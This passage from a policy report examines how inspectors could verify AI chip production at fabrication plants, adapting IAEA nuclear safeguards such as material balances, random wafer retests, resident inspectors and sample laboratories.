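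The operator would then need a memory maker willing to falsify its books too, or a chip design that used different memory. Memory stacks can be faulty or damaged in packaging, so inspectors would have to control those rejects as well.

### Watching the doors

Cameras should work well in storerooms and at loading docks, where wafers and boxed chips leave in bulk. They would be much less effective at catching people who carry chips out on foot. Before any thinning, the 6,400 dies would weigh about 9 kg and take up 4 litres, so one person could carry them in a bag.

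In Rokkasho's plutonium store, neutron detectors back up the cameras. Inspectors at a chip plant would not have this backup, because chips emit no radiation. The plant could use door seals, scales and X-ray machines for outgoing freight, but none of these would identify an AI chip as readily as a neutron detector identifies plutonium.

It is probably best to rely less on monitoring the exits. If every wafer and die has a number, a theft leaves a gap in the list regardless of which exit the thief used. The gap doesn't show where the dies went, so inspectors would still need to investigate quickly.

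### Checking the building and its supplies

Design verification should be easier than at Rokkasho in one respect, because a chip plant's clean room, unlike Rokkasho's radioactive cells, stays open to people in protective suits. Inspectors could return whenever the operator moved or replaced machines. They would count the lithography machines and look for undeclared exits, test stations and packaging lines.

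The plant's capacity sets only a loose limit on its output. TSMC's *Company Profile* gives a 2025 capacity of more than 17 million 300 mm wafers, or the equivalent in smaller ones. The company's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) puts shipments at 15.0 million. The difference of about 2 million wafers would yield some 90 million working dies like those in the example, although much of the spare capacity may be on older lines that couldn't make them.

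Electricity use is more useful for checking a plant that is supposed to be shut than one that is running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using it, along with satellite images, to confirm that a plant has stopped. In a running plant, making 1 per cent more wafers would probably change electricity use too little to notice.

Deliveries of blank wafers are a better check on production, since every wafer start uses a blank. If suppliers delivered 11,000 blanks and the plant declared 10,500 starts, inspectors could look for the other 500 in the storeroom. This would expose undeclared starts but not a falsely declared yield.

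None of these checks would find a plant that inspectors didn't know existed. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret plant for leading AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. Their case is weaker for packaging, where they say TSMC has no alternative at comparable scale or yield. Someone with a few thousand stolen dies wouldn't need that scale and might accept spoiling half of them.

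### Random tests and resident inspectors

The IAEA's random inspections of uranium fuel plants already check discrete items, so the method would need little change for a chip plant. The plant would declare how many working dies each wafer held before knowing which wafers inspectors would test. It would then hold each wafer for an agreed time. A two-day wait would add little to a process that takes months.

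If inspectors retested 50 of the 10,000 wafers each month, they would almost certainly catch an operator who hid one good die on each of 6,400 wafers. If the operator instead declared 143 good wafers worthless, hiding about the same number of dies, the chance of detection would be 51 per cent in one month and 99 per cent over six. Inspectors could improve these odds by testing every wafer declared worthless.

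Avellar and Grunewald suggest a related check on chips already sold, in which the owner has to return randomly chosen ones at short notice. They rate this as highly effective, but nobody yet uses it to verify export controls.

The IAEA kept inspectors at the Tokai reprocessing plant around the clock whenever it ran, so physical inspections can be continuous, contrary to what *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* claims. The paper is right that they take a lot of labour.

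Staffing one post around the clock for a year, in eight-hour shifts, takes 1,095 person-days. Two posts at each of 20 advanced chip plants would take 43,800 person-days, or about 200 inspectors working 220 days each. Covering packaging, testing and memory plants as well would take more inspectors.

Resident inspectors would be most useful for noticing routes that a plant's records leave out, as the IAEA did when it learned about the filtered samples at Karlsruhe. A chip plant might send samples to customers, remove chips to study why they failed, or receive faulty ones back. Scher and Thiergart would also have inspectors interview employees and audit inventories.

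### Sharing the plant's instruments

Inspectors could install their own readers and cameras at a few points but would probably need copies of the plant's data for the rest. As at Rokkasho, planning the authentication before installing the equipment would be cheaper.

Sharing a count is safer than sharing a weight, because a correct count has no error for the operator to exploit.

Test results are riskier to rely on because the operator sets the test limits. The operator could tighten a limit so that good dies fail, and inspectors who copied every result directly from the test machine would still count those dies as rejects. To catch this, inspectors would have to retest some rejects using their own limits.

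### A laboratory for sampled chips

Inspectors also need to know what kind of chip they are counting. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that an independent laboratory could infer various performance characteristics of a finished chip by taking it apart. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing the published design of a security processor with scans of randomly selected chips.

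A laboratory could probably confirm a chip's declared type by measuring the die, looking for the circuits that multiply matrices and the connections to memory, and timing a standard calculation on a packaged chip.

Many of the samples should come from wafers the plant says contain no AI chips, because a dishonest operator would declare AI chips as something else. If one in 1,000 of those wafers were falsely declared, inspectors would need about 3,000 random samples for a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of them.

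Cameras could narrow the search. A wafer of phone chips typically has hundreds of small dies, while a wafer of 800 mm² dies has about 64, so a photograph would usually be enough to tell them apart. The laboratory could then concentrate on large dies and on small ones that a designer might combine into an AI chip.

The original reasons for putting a laboratory inside the plant mostly don't apply to chips, which are not radioactive and won't change if sealed for a month. Secrecy would be a better reason, because an on-site laboratory could examine the samples, destroy them there and report only their type.

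Even a correct count of chips of the right type would not show that each chip was built as designed. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) considers comprehensive inspection of a finished chip infeasible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that in an agreement between the United States and China, a verifier might not trust the companies that designed and made the chips.

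### Trade secrets

Yield would be the hardest figure to keep from inspectors, because anyone who counts both working dies and rejects can calculate it. Other figures are less sensitive, since TSMC already publishes its total wafer shipments each quarter and anyone who buys a chip can measure its size.

Inspectors could account for wafers in a chip plant's processing area separately, as the IAEA allows for commercially sensitive steps, by counting them only at the entrance and exit. They would not see the recipes or machine settings, but they could no longer use the readers at the lithography machines.

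A sealed computer could keep the plant's yield secret by adding up the counts and reporting only whether they balanced. Both sides would have to trust its software, so it would need the same kind of vulnerability tests as the IAEA's shared instruments. Krawec notes that states' declarations to the IAEA are confidential and suggests treating hardware inventories the same way.

These measures would not fully resolve what Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security trade-off, because resident inspectors would learn things simply by being in the plant. An agreement might have to limit monitoring around the most sensitive machines to instruments and occasional escorted visits.

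### Many products and several countries

In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers, using 305 technologies. AI chips probably take up a small share of its wafers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If each had one 800 mm² die and the yield was 70 per cent, they would have taken about 450,000 wafers to make. That is 3 per cent of the wafers TSMC shipped in 2025, so its published wafer total is almost useless for checking AI chip output.

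Inspectors could use masks to identify which wafers to follow. A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip, and each product needs its own set. Inspectors could seal the sets for AI chips in storage and record each time the plant used them. An operator could still use an undeclared set, which inspectors would have to detect with the cameras and laboratory.

Production is also spread over several countries. TSMC says its group has 300 mm wafer plants in Taiwan, the United States, China and Japan. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (2020) notes that companies often send testing and packaging abroad, sometimes to plants the designer can't trust.

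Inspectors could keep a separate balance for each site and check one plant's shipments against the next plant's receipts. But they would need access in every country along the route, and a single refusal would leave a gap in the accounting or, under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, halt AI chip production at the plant they couldn't inspect.

Chips would also need protection between sites. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that it becomes easier to acquire enough chips in transit when a violation requires fewer of them. Some chips could help verify their own location by responding to trusted servers, because the response delay limits how far they can be from the server. Avellar and Grunewald say that this reveals little about chips that have not yet been installed. Until installation, inspectors would need seals and a prompt count on arrival, much as they do for plutonium canisters.

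### Chips that already exist

Even perfect monitoring of new production would miss the chips made before it began. Epoch AI's estimate covers 20.2 million chips. It traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China, leaving 3.36 million with a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. It had identified which facilities house the chips for only 15 per cent of the total, although it was looking only for large facilities.

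A 1 per cent error in the total would be about 202,000 chips. The operator in the yield example would need more than two and a half years to hide that many dies.

A nuclear material balance also needs an opening inventory, but inspectors can start watching a new reprocessing plant before its first fuel arrives. A chip inspectorate would have to start with millions of chips already in use.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only when an agreement began, if all later production stayed under control. Production records would become more useful as the older chips wore out or became outdated. In the first few years, however, the records would not be enough to show how many AI chips a country had.
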